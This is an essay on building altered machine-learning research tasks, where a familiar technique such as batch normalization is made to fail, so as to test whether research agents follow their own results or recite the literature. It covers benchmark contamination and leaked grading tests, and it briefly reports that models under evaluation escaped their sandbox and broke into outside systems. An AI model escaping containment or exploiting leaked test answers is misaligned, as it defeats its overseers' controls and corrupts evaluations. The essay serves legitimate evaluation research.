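# Machine Learning Research Tasks Altered So That a Well-Known Technique Fails

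## What these tests are for

A research agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines it more loosely as a system that picks the next action, in place of a person, in at least one stage of research. People who rely on such agents want to know whether an agent's conclusions come from its experiments. One way to find out is to take a task in which a well-known technique normally helps, change the task so that the technique no longer helps, and see whether the agent drops the technique once its own results show that it isn't helping.

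Suppose a researcher gives an agent the code for a deep neural network that trains slowly and asks it to reach the same accuracy in fewer training steps. On its first try, the agent adds batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals passing through the network, and training speeds up. The agent measures the gain and, in a sensible report, attributes the slow training to badly scaled signals.

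The AI might have looked at the training curves, suspected the scaling, and tested that suspicion. It might equally have added the layer because many tutorials on deep networks do, and written the diagnosis afterwards. The researcher would see the same code, the same speed-up and quite possibly the same report in both cases, and so can learn almost nothing from them about whether the AI relied on evidence or memory.

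Probability makes this exact. An observation separates two explanations only as far as it is likelier under one than under the other. Suppose an agent that reasons from evidence would add batch normalization 90 times in 100 on this task, and an agent that recites would add it 98 times in 100. Seeing the layer appear then shifts the odds between the two by a factor of 98/90, or about 1.09, which is next to nothing. (The difficulty is general: Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that no score computed from a single run on the original data can settle whether an answer rests on that data.)

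A second task can separate the two explanations if they predict different behaviour on it. In the standard version, batch normalization helps, as the literature says it should. The altered version has the same instructions and interface, but its designers have changed something underneath so that batch normalization is useless or harmful. An agent that follows its results will drop the layer, while one that recites the literature will keep it or keep returning to it.

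An agent is not at fault for using what it remembers, since a good human engineer would also try batch normalization early. The engineer has a prior, which is an estimate of how probable a claim is before seeing evidence from the current task, and one bad run should not overturn a prior based on a large literature. Suppose an agent is 95% confident that batch normalization will help, and each careful comparison gives a result that is four times more likely if it does not. The agent's confidence should fall to 83% after one such result, 54% after two and 23% after three. A second attempt after one failure may therefore be good reasoning, but a tenth is hard to defend. Zhang and Li's measure is similarly tolerant, because it does not penalise prior knowledge and depends only on whether the answer still responds to the evidence.

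### Knowing the outcome without having seen the answer

The agent starts the training-speed task with outcome knowledge, which means it knows that a method worked but has not seen the solution to the task. This is easy to confuse with the cruder problem of a model having seen the test itself.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents the cruder problem in recent models. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a public model from Baidu, answered one programming problem from the HumanEval test set and then wrote out the next four in order, though none of them was in its input. It included their reference solutions and even reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. By a strict count, 96% of the HumanEval problems leaked like this. When Kimi K3.1 Pro listed its instructions for a music task, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden grading test.

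Even if the task is new and no solution file for it exists, the model will have repeatedly seen the claim that batch normalization speeds up training.

Mishra and Sahu (2025), in *AInstein*, give some idea of how much language models can do with stored knowledge. They gave models research problems from 1,214 papers of ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and allowed no retrieval or other outside help. The models succeeded on over 70% of the problems, as judged by another language model, but strictly rediscovered the published solution less than 19% of the time. Mishra and Sahu interpret the gap as a sign of genuine problem-solving rather than associative recall. They may well be right that the models weren't recalling the particular paper, but the gap is little evidence against the models using general knowledge of what tends to work. Such knowledge would help most on familiar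 methodological ground, where the models did best. Because the models proposed acceptable methods without consulting any experimental results, a good method in an agent's final report is weak evidence that its experiments contributed anything.

Researchers call this kind of leak contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts such leaks into five kinds by their remedy. The last column of the table below applies the five kinds to the training-speed task.

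| Kind | What reaches the model | What closes it | In the training-speed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | Keeping the item private; removing it from training data | The task and its winning script sit in a public code repository |
| Derivative | The documents behind the item | Control over sources; items that combine several sources | The model has read the paper that supplied the network |
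| Temporal | The outcome of a question that was open when the evidence was gathered | Questions still open at the training cutoff | The agent must predict which of two methods wins, and the result is already out |
| Distributional | The pattern that the item follows | Changes that preserve the skill under test; freshly generated items | The network is new, but it resembles countless examples in which normalization helps |
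| Acquired | The answer itself, during the run | Clean and isolated environments; reading the transcripts | The agent finds the winning script in a leftover folder or on the web |

Angulo and colleagues stress that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. Outcome knowledge about batch normalization is closest to the distributional kind, but whether it counts as contamination depends on what the score is supposed to show. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by a route other than the capability claimed. Memory is therefore a legitimate route if the claim is that an agent can speed up training, but it invalidates the measurement if the claim is that the agent learns from its experiments.

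For the distributional kind, they propose fixing a family of changes in advance, such as new names or altered numbers, and reporting scores on the original and changed items side by side. An altered research task goes further by changing the right answer while still testing the same skill, which is finding out by experiment what works.

### Why the usual defences leave it in place

To stop models from recalling or looking up solutions, benchmark builders mostly write tasks newer than the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends), hide the solutions, and cut off web access. DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks, combines several of these precautions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch, never merged them into the public projects they concern, and run the agents without internet access.

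These precautions close real leaks. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage through web search: results that expose a benchmark's name or question identifiers, pages that supply the context of a question, such as its source article, and pages that contain the answer. An agent without web access meets none of them. (Unless it gets out: in July 2026, Angulo and colleagues recount, models under evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into outside systems.)

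Even a task written after a model's training cutoff may have a solution that was in the model's training data, such as batch normalization, which dates from 2015. Hiding the solution achieves little when it is one of the first things a practitioner would try. Biology benchmarks have the same problem. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) points out that their designers remove the conclusion from a task but may leave in a recognisable gene or drug, so an agent can use prior knowledge of that name instead of the evidence supplied.

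Even DeepSWE shows a hint of this. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of its tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in which the success rate on the changed tasks fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The changed tasks may be harder, which would explain some of the drop, but a drop is also what one would expect if the models were familiar with the original tasks despite the precautions.

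In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the effect of memory in machine learning research itself. Their benchmark gives an agent the research question, datasets and evaluation criteria from a published study, but withholds the experimental design and conclusion. One task, for example, concerns how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long input. The published answer is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle. The agent designs and runs its own experiments and writes a conclusion, which a judging model compares with the published findings claim by claim. The result is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

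Wang and colleagues split their tasks by whether the source study appeared before or after the model's cutoff. They also split them by difficulty, so that a run of easy older papers could not pass for memory. These are the average scores for one agent framework running two OpenAI models of 2025, with the number of tasks in brackets:

| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after | gpt-5, before cutoff | gpt-5, after |
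|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Scores were not consistently higher on studies from before the cutoff, as they should be if the agents were reciting papers. On hard tasks, both models did better on the newer studies. A repeat with 40 tasks instead of 30 showed the same broad pattern. Wang and colleagues say the result suggests that there is no strong contamination signal, but they do not offer it as proof. Some cells hold only one or two tasks, the cutoff dates are approximate, and the composition of the training data is unknown. They also left web search open, although they found no agent looking for the source paper when they inspected the logs.

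Even with far more tasks, comparing scores on studies from before and after the cutoff date could detect only memory of a particular paper. If general familiarity with how language models behave helps equally in predicting the outcomes of old and new studies, it raises both scores by the same amount and the difference stays at zero.

Wang and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on dates: an agent that has read the source paper must still write correct code, run it and draw its conclusion from the actual outputs. This is reasonable for the coding, but nothing in the scoring enforces the last step. The judge compares the conclusion with the published finding, so an agent that ran a careless experiment and then wrote down what it expected would score as well as one that read its own plots. The benchmark's error analysis gives some reason for concern, because faulty conclusions,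 including some that the evidence did not support, were among the main sources of failure, along with poor planning. Since the correct answer is always the published one, an agent would reach the same conclusion from memory as from evidence, as with batch normalization.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers were separating the two on purpose before today's research agents existed. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks and changed a usually unstated assumption in each. They had models add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and work with a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero.

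"Reasoning or Reciting?" describes a task as a function from an input to an output under a "world", the set of conditions that hold. Most text on the internet assumes the same conditions, which make up the default world. A counterfactual world changes one of them but keeps the general reasoning procedure. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. You write 3 and carry 1, and the sum is 63. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about equally well in both worlds, if the two are about equally hard. A model whose procedure fits only the default world should do worse in the counterfactual one.

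A low score could also mean that the model did not understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much simpler question that still depends on the altered condition. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next (in base 9, 28 is followed by 30). GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 90% of these right in base 9. On two-digit addition, it scored 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9, a gap far too large to be explained by misreading the instruction. In chess, it always named the new starting squares correctly when pieces were swapped, but it judged only 53.6% of openings correctly, compared with 87.8% under the normal setup and 50% expected from guessing.

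Wu and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Base 9 may be harder in itself, and there is no objective measure of difficulty to check this against. GPT-4 could also do the task with help, since 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its base-9 score to 88.4%. They also found that GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. This matters when designing an altered task, because the model may also remember an unusual condition if people have written about it. They conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist on a continuum.

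Models newer than GPT-4 still show the effect. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares ordinary riddles with altered ones that contain no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% on the ordinary riddles to 30.1% on the altered ones, and still searched for an ingenious solution in 78% of the altered trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. Models with similar scores on the standard items can score very differently on the altered ones, which is a good practical reason to run both.

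Wu and colleagues told their models the new rule, and GPT-4 still failed to apply it. The instructions for an altered research task are identical to those for the standard version, so the agent can discover that batch normalization has stopped working only from the results of its own runs. This makes the test harder, because the agent has to suspect that something is different, run the comparison that would reveal it, and then trust that comparison over a large literature.

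Starting with batch normalization is sensible in both versions of the task, because the agent cannot yet know which one it has. The mistake is to keep using it after the agent's own results suggest that it doesn't work, so the tests should measure this persistence. No published benchmark appears to measure exactly this for machine learning techniques. The nearest evidence comes from agents working on related machine learning tasks, and from altered tasks in biology, physics, medicine and mathematics.

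## Choosing the technique and how it should fail

An altered task works only if the agent starts out expecting the technique to help. Suppose an agent is only 60% confident that batch normalization will help, and then gets one careful result that is four times more likely if it doesn't. Its confidence should fall to 27%, so dropping the layer at once would show very little. Designers therefore need a technique in which the model has high confidence, and they should measure that confidence for every model they plan to test.

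Zhang and Li give an idea of how much the belief matters. When they reversed the evidence in gene data, agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs. Also hiding the gene names, which gave the agents much less to remember without changing the data, raised the share to 93%.

### Measuring what the model expects

The simplest check is to give the model the task description and ask what it would do, without letting it run anything. Mishra and Sahu's *AInstein* used this approach. One model reduced each paper's abstract to a problem statement that did not hint at the solution, and another proposed a method from that statement alone. A judge then scored from 0 to 5 how closely the proposal matched the published method. Only a 5, which required the proposal to directly state the paper's core idea, counted as strict rediscovery.

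To measure a prior, the designers replace the published method with the familiar technique. They might ask for a solution 50 times and count how often batch normalization comes up. If it comes up 45 times, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 79% to 96%, which is precise enough for this purpose.

Mishra and Sahu's prompt needs changing, though, because it asked for a novel, non-obvious approach, and critics marked each draft for novelty. Batch normalization is neither novel nor non-obvious, so a model given those instructions would probably name it less often than it would use it. Even with those instructions, both models proposed well-established probabilistic methods for a problem about graph neural networks whose published solution used spiking neurons. The problem statement can also reveal too much. For example, "The network trains slowly because its signals are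 badly scaled" nearly names the answer. The safest option is to use the exact instructions that the agent will get later.

Designers also have to decide in advance what counts as the technique. A model might propose layer normalization, a closely related method that rescales each example separately. On a scale like Mishra and Sahu's, that proposal might score a 4. Whether to count it depends on whether the altered task breaks layer normalization too.

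One model's rediscovery rate is a poor guide to another's. In AInstein, the strict rediscovery rate was 14% to 19% when GPT-OSS-120B wrote the solutions, and 4% to 9% when Qwen-235B or Mistral-24B did.

How often a model names a technique doesn't show how much improvement the model would predict from it. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) measured such predictions directly in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They showed five models the code for a past machine learning competition, its current score and a proposed change, and asked for the score after the change. Over 269 changes, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and the worst, Kimi K3, 69%. All five underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations of the outcomes on that task, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about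 1.2 standard deviations and Kimi K3 about 0.5. A model can therefore predict only a small gain from batch normalization and still be confident that it helps, so the direction of the prediction is a better guide than its size.

Such forecasts may have improved quickly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models such as o3 did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas. Picking between ideas differs from forecasting a code change, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, they are a good reason to repeat the check whenever a new model comes out.

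### Forbidden, useless, harmful, or harmful only at scale

Once the designers know that the model expects the technique to help, they have to decide what should go wrong. The easiest option is to forbid the technique. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering problems from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, includes a task like this. The agent must build and train a language model that fills in masked words, using only a few kinds of operation. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) lists the permitted ones as embedding layers, linear layers, basic element-by-element arithmetic, matrix multiplication (including PyTorch's more general einsum function) and the ReLU activation. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) names some of what this excludes, including one-dimensional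 convolution layers, softmax, normalization layers and division, so the permitted "basic arithmetic" evidently doesn't cover division.

An agent doesn't need an experiment to learn that normalization layers are forbidden, because the ban is in the instructions. Krishna and colleagues' agent, which ran on Amazon's Nova Premier, found forbidden layers by reading the starter code and replaced them with permitted equivalents.

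Convolution also remains a good answer under the ban, which removes only the ready-made layer. The score on this task is the logarithm of the model's loss minus 1.5, so lower is better. The starting model scores 1.84 and the official solution 1.13. Liu and colleagues describe four runs, two with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two with Sonnet 4.6. All four agents rebuilt convolution out of permitted operations and beat the official solution, scoring from 0.69 to 1.03. They had reference material on the official solution, which uses the same workaround, so they may not have thought of it themselves. The task tests ingenuity and obedience under constraints, and an agent that relied entirely on memory could do very well on it.

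One of these runs did show something closer to persistence. A Sonnet 4.6 agent had notes from an older model's earlier runs, and the notes recommended an attention mechanism built from ReLU. The agent trained that design and several others, dropping each after a bad score and moving on to another alternative. None beat plain convolution, and the agent finished at 1.02. The Sonnet 4.6 agent without the notes committed to one convolutional design and reached 0.69. The notes helped Sonnet 4.5, and each condition had only one run, so this is only an anecdote. Still, the agent lost time because of an expectation that its own results kept contradicting, not because of the ban.

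A technique can also have no effect. Random image flipping, for instance, adds mirror images to the training data. If the dataset already contains the mirror image of every picture, flipping adds no new images.

A useless technique is hard for the agent to detect. Suppose that accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and that the agent trains three networks with flip augmentation and three without. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The agent can't tell a true effect of zero from a gain of half a point, and if published results show a gain of about that size, keeping the flips is defensible. The task therefore needs to give a useless technique a drawback, for example by setting a time limit so that each extra layer leaves time for fewer training steps, or give the agent enough compute for many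 repeated runs.

If the flips lowered accuracy by three points instead, the same six runs would show a difference of more than seven standard errors. Flips could easily harm a classifier that must tell left-turn signs from right-turn signs, since a flipped left-turn sign looks like a right-turn sign but keeps its old label. Harm gives the agent clear evidence against the technique, and an agent that keeps using it anyway ends up with lower accuracy.

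The harm can be too dramatic, however. If training crashes as soon as the agent adds batch normalization, a sensible engineer would suspect a bug and try again, so it would be hard to tell whether an agent that retries is debugging or being stubborn. In the most useful altered version, the network trains normally with the technique but ends up clearly worse than without it.

Finally, a technique may help on a small scale but harm on a large one. Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network doesn't memorise its examples, often follows this pattern. It tends to help a network that goes over a small dataset many times, but can harm one that sees a huge dataset once. An agent that tries dropout on a small sample to save time would see it help. Keeping it at that stage would not be persistence, because the agent has no evidence against it yet. Such a task mainly tests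 whether the agent checks that a result from a small sample holds at full size. This check matters because results often fail to carry over. For example, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that algorithms developed by agents often did worse on unseen datasets than on the ones used to develop them.

Persistence can be measured only after the agent has seen the technique fail at large scale, and large runs take a lot of compute. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) collects more than 2,600 experiments on training and running language models. They took over 171,000 H100 GPU-hours, or roughly 66 each. At that rate, an agent that made ten comparisons, with one run on each side, would use about 1,300 GPU-hours.

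The best default for measuring persistence is for the technique to do moderate harm at small scale. The agent can detect that harm with little compute and can't reasonably explain it away for long.

### When the model remembers the exception too

Batch normalization rescales its inputs using averages over the current batch of examples. With only two examples in a batch, those averages are very noisy, and the layer can hurt performance. This weakness is well known and is a standard argument for other normalization layers, so if a task is altered to use tiny batches, an agent that drops the layer may have remembered the weakness rather than followed its results.

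This is a problem only when the agent abandons the technique. An agent that keeps batch normalization after several bad results has failed to follow the evidence, whether or not the literature records the exception. If anything, the failure is worse when the exception is recorded, because memory could have helped. Designers can also look at timing, since an agent that avoids the layer before running anything has probably relied on memory. If the agent switches after a bad run, the run may merely have reminded it of the exception. Human experts also diagnose problems by recalling known exceptions, and this is good practice as long as the agent then tests the diagnosis.

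Designers can check in advance whether the model has already learned the exception by asking it when batch normalization fails and seeing whether its list includes their planned cause. Following Bansal and colleagues, they can also ask it to forecast the results on both versions before any run. If it predicts a gain on the standard version and a loss on the altered one, it has either learned the exception already or can infer the failure from the altered code.

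It is hard to be sure that an exception is new. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, asked three models to work out the rules of physical worlds unlike ours. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in a world that follows Aristotle's mechanics, 6 of 15 in an invented world where force equals mass times velocity, and none of 15 in an invented world with new laws in four areas of physics. Force proportional to velocity is also a common modern summary of Aristotle, so the models may have met both of the first two worlds before, and the equal scores are weak evidence that having read about a framework doesn't help. The world with new laws in four areas was also harder in other ways, so the models may have failed there for reasons other than its novelty.

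One remedy is to combine ordinary conditions that nobody has published together. Goldie and colleagues' generator, DiscoGen, builds research tasks from a short configuration file, which sets the datasets for development and for the final test, and the parts of the algorithm that the agent must develop. If a field has *m* such parts, *d* datasets and *b* variants of the codebase, the number of possible tasks is

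6*b* × (2^*m* − 1) × (3^*d* − 2^(*d*+1) + 1).

The factor of 6 is three ways of scoring times two starting points. The first bracket is the number of ways to open at least one part to the agent. The second is the number of ways to assign each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one in development and one in testing. With three parts, four datasets and one codebase, there are already 2,100 possible tasks, and most of them will never have appeared in a paper.

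This remedy makes the task only slightly less realistic, because researchers use all the ingredients. But it takes computing time, because the technique may not fail in a given combination. Suppose it fails in one combination out of 20, and the designers train three networks with it and three without for each. They would need about 120 runs on average to find one failure. They would also have to repeat any apparent failure with new random seeds, because some will be due to chance. The failure must also depend on the combination. If tiny batches alone explain it, the agent can still succeed by relying on that known exception, however unusual the rest of the task is.

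Designers can instead control the failure with a hidden number. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this in a sequence of five tasks in which an agent must find the formula behind noisy data. A symmetry that was useful earlier fails in the fourth task, where the formula contains a cubic term, so an agent that assumes the symmetry without checking will get the formula wrong. Qin and colleagues draw the size of the cubic term at random, scatter the four relevant variables among ten irrelevant ones, and keep the values in a private file.

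The agent can still find evidence against symmetry in the training data. With coefficients in the middle of their ranges, the cubic term is about 36% as large as the squared term at the edge of that data, where the noise is only 1% of the target's spread. At the edge of the test data it is about 85% as large, so wrongly assuming symmetry causes larger errors there. However, the agent learns to expect symmetry from the earlier tasks rather than from the literature. Published exceptions are therefore not a concern, but the task can't show how an agent treats knowledge from its own training.

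NewtonBench, a physics benchmark, applies the same idea to laws that models have memorized. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 324 tasks alter well-known laws while keeping the units consistent, and that the agent must find the altered law by experiment. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), the tasks cover 12 areas of physics, each with three versions of the law, three levels of difficulty for the equation and three for the surrounding system.

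In a machine learning task, the hidden number could control how much useful information the technique destroys, so that the technique would still help at low settings but do harm at high ones. Designers could run the same task at several settings and see whether agents abandon the technique sooner as the harm grows. An agent can't recall the setting from a paper. However, the task would be artificial, because real datasets seldom come with a planted coefficient, and an agent that notices something odd about the data may start looking for the trick.

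A third possibility is to build several altered versions of the task, in which the technique fails for different reasons. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has a simulated room with ordinary physics as a control, and 14 other scenes that each change one law. With a similar set of tasks for batch normalization, an agent that remembered only one exception would do well on one altered version and badly on the rest. If there were four versions and the agent had an even chance of knowing each exception, independently of the others, it would know all four only one time in 16. That estimate is optimistic, since a model that has read about one weakness of batch normalization has probably read about several. Each version can be quite realistic, but the designers have to build, check and run every one.

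The remedies work well together. A good set might contain one altered version with a famous exception and two or three with hidden or unpublished causes, all about equally harmful. If agents drop the technique promptly in the famous case but keep using it in the others, they were probably remembering the exception.

### Comparing candidates

No technique combines a strong prior in its favor with an easy failure, few known exceptions and experiments that need little compute. Cosine learning-rate schedules, which shrink the training steps along a cosine curve, illustrate the difficulty. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code treats them as a creative breakthrough in run after run, although they have long been standard practice. The agent clearly favors them, but a sensible alternative schedule often does nearly as well, so showing that the cosine schedule is the wrong choice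 could take many runs.

Batch normalization and image flipping look like the best starting points, because designers can test them on small networks and make them clearly harmful. Their main drawback is that they have known exceptions. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of pairs of examples, has a weaker prior but already helps on some datasets and hurts on others. The ratings below are judgements, and anyone building a test should replace the column on priors with measured rates for the models involved.

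| Technique | Strength of prior | Ease of breaking | Known exceptions | Cost per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Very strong | Moderate: change how batches are put together | Several, including tiny batches and recurrent networks | Low |
| Horizontal flipping | Strong for photographs | Easy: make the label depend on left and right | One main kind, but very well known: text, digits, road signs | Low |
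| Dropout | Strong for small datasets | Easy: supply far more data | A few, including single-pass training on large datasets | Low for small networks, high for a reversal at scale |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Very strong | Hard: the alternatives are often nearly as good | Few, mainly training runs of unknown length | Medium to high, because small differences need many runs |
| Mixup | Moderate | Moderate: choose data for which blends make little sense | A few, mostly tied to particular datasets | Medium |

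## Making a normalization layer fail

A normalization layer shifts and rescales the numbers inside a network so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two best-known kinds, batch normalization and layer normalization, average over different sets of numbers, so different changes to a task make them fail.

Batch normalization works on one feature at a time, a feature being a number that the network computes for every example. The layer takes the feature's values across a batch of examples, computes their mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and replaces each value *x* with

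*y* = *γ*(*x* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*) + *β*.

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero, and the network learns the gain *γ* and the shift *β*. At test time the layer replaces the batch mean and variance with fixed estimates, usually running averages from training, so that the prediction for one example doesn't depend on the others.

Layer normalization uses the same formula but computes *μ* and *σ*² over all the features of a single example. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) proposed it partly because it works with any batch size. It also does the same computation in training and testing.

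Both layers usually speed up training. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) trained an image classifier that needed 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding batch normalization alone cut this to 13.3 million, and also raising the learning rate and making a few other changes cut it to 2.1 million. Researchers still disagree about why batch normalization works, but part of the explanation follows from the math. Multiplying all the weights that feed a batch normalization layer by a constant leaves its output unchanged, and larger weights get smaller gradients, so a high learning rate is less likely to make training diverge. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate fivefold without normalization, the network's parameters overflowed.

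### Do networks still need normalization?

The standard version of the task has to reward normalization, and recent work makes this less certain for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which computes tanh(*αx*) with a learned *α* and then applies the usual gain and shift. DyT squashes extreme values but computes no averages. A 70-billion-parameter language model reached the same training loss, 1.45, with DyT as with normalization. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar S-shaped function, Derf, that beat layer normalization on images, speech and DNA and tied with it on a small language model.

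Later results are more mixed. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found that the effect of replacing layer normalization with DyT depends on the amount of data. In a 64-million-parameter language model, DyT lowered validation loss by 27.3% with 1 million training tokens but raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. Two of six DyT runs with a more modern architecture failed to train. These models had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, against the roughly 20 that researchers consider optimal, so the results don't contradict those of Zhu and colleagues. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) also reports less stable training and worse final performance with DyT, and attributes this to the loss of normalization's rescaling effect. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) instead starts with ordinary normalization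 and gradually removes selected internal normalization layers during training.

According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released since 2023 still use RMSNorm, a form of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. The evidence suggests that a transformer needs something to keep its signals in range, but not necessarily a normalization layer. An agent that removes layer normalization from a transformer may therefore lose very little performance, which makes transformers a poor choice for the standard version of the task.

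Older convolutional networks are a better choice. When Zhu and colleagues replaced batch normalization with DyT in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.9%. However, they kept the settings that suited batch normalization, and other researchers have trained good networks of this type without normalization by combining several other techniques. Designers should still check that the layer helps in their own network.

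Verma's small-data setup would probably make a poor altered task, even though layer normalization clearly does worse there. The normalized network memorised its training data, and its validation loss of 9.38 was not far below the 10.82 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give. An agent could probably avoid most of that harm by stopping training earlier, and would then have no reason to drop the layer.

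### Breaking it through the batch

The simplest way to break batch normalization is to give it two examples at a time. Suppose a feature has the values 3 and 7. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2, so the normalized values are −1 and +1. If the values are 3 and 700, the mean is 351.5 and the standard deviation is 348.5, so the normalized values are again −1 and +1. As long as *ε* is negligible, any two different values give this result, and the output preserves only their order. This is a special case of a bound in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019), which proves that, before the gain and shift, no normalized value in a batch of *B* can exceed √(*B* − 1) in absolute value. This limit is 1 for two examples and about 5.6 for 32.

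The result for one example also depends on the other example in its batch. A value of 3 becomes −1 when paired with a 7 but +1 when paired with a 1. Over many batches, the layer's output still roughly reflects where a value ranks, but any single training step is very noisy.

The layers below have a worse problem, because they learn from how the output responds to small changes in their own values, and here it hardly responds. If the two values differ by 2*d*, the normalized values are ±*d*/√(*d*² + *ε*), and their slope with respect to *d* has magnitude *ε*/(*d*² + *ε*)^(3/2). With *d* = 2 and *ε* = 0.00001, a common default, the slope is about 0.000001.

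This complete collapse happens in fully connected networks. The harm is much milder in convolutional networks, which compute each feature at many positions in an image. Batch normalization pools all of these positions, so two images with 7 × 7 positions each supply 98 values per feature instead of two. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, measured the harm by training ResNet-50 with 256 images per update while varying the number of images in each normalization batch. The error rate was 23.5% with 32 images per normalization batch and 35.5% with two.

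Most of that gap arises at test time, when fixed averages replace the noisy ones the network trained with. Wu and Johnson found that estimating the fixed averages more accurately recovered 3.5 points, and using batch averages at test time recovered about 6.5 more. The second fix is usually illegitimate because each prediction then depends on the other test images. This kind of failure suits an altered task well because training still runs normally.

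Wu and Johnson use one batch size for normalization and another for weight updates, and this separation is worth copying. If the network also updated its weights after every two images, training would become noisier with or without normalization, and the designers couldn't tell how much of the harm came from the layer. They can avoid this by processing two images at a time and adding up the gradients from 128 pairs before each update. Limited memory is a plausible reason to give for the small batches, since Wu and He (2018) point out in *Group Normalization* that it forces them in object detection, segmentation and video.

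The reference solution is Wu and He's group normalization, which divides the features of each example into groups and averages within each group. With two images per batch, ResNet-50's error was 10.6 percentage points lower with group normalization than with batch normalization. Because batch normalization's weakness with tiny batches is so well known, the two-example task works best as the famous case in a set of altered versions.

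Designers also need a rule for agents that repair batch normalization instead of dropping it. Wu and Johnson trained with pairs for 80 epochs, then froze the averages for the last 20, and reached an error of 25.2%. An agent that does this has responded to its results, even though batch normalization still appears in its code.

#### Batches from one class or source

A less well-known way to make the layer fail is to keep the batches large but fill each one with examples of a single class. Suppose a feature is 9 for half the cats and 11 for the rest, and 19 or 21 for dogs, so it separates the classes perfectly. The table below gives its normalized values without the gain and shift. The last column assumes that the network trained on single-class batches and uses running averages at test time.

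| Example | Mixed batch | Single-class batch | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, 9 | −1.18 | −1 | −6 |
| Cat, 11 | −0.78 | +1 | −4 |
| Dog, 19 | +0.78 | −1 | +4 |
| Dog, 21 | +1.18 | +1 | +6 |

In a mixed batch, normalization makes cats negative and dogs positive. In single-class batches, subtracting the batch mean removes the difference between the classes, so a cat at 9 and a dog at 19 both become −1. The difference returns at test time because the same running mean, 15, is subtracted from both classes. But the running variance is only 1, since it averages the variance within batches and leaves out the variance between them. The later layers therefore receive values as large as 6, although this feature was always −1 or +1 in training.

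A network can also exploit the way examples are grouped into batches. Wu and Johnson repeated an earlier experiment in which every batch of 32 images held 16 classes with two images each. The network learned to use the presence of a second image with the same label. It predicted well on batches with this pattern and badly on random ones, so an agent that watched only the training loss would miss the problem.

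Single-class batches also disturb training without normalization. If one update uses only cats, it pushes the network towards predicting "cat" for everything, and the next update, on dogs, pushes it back. A network with batch normalization would do badly on such a task, but so might any other network. Designers must therefore train the unnormalized network on both mixed and single-class batches, and should attribute to the layer only the harm beyond what single-class batches do to that network.

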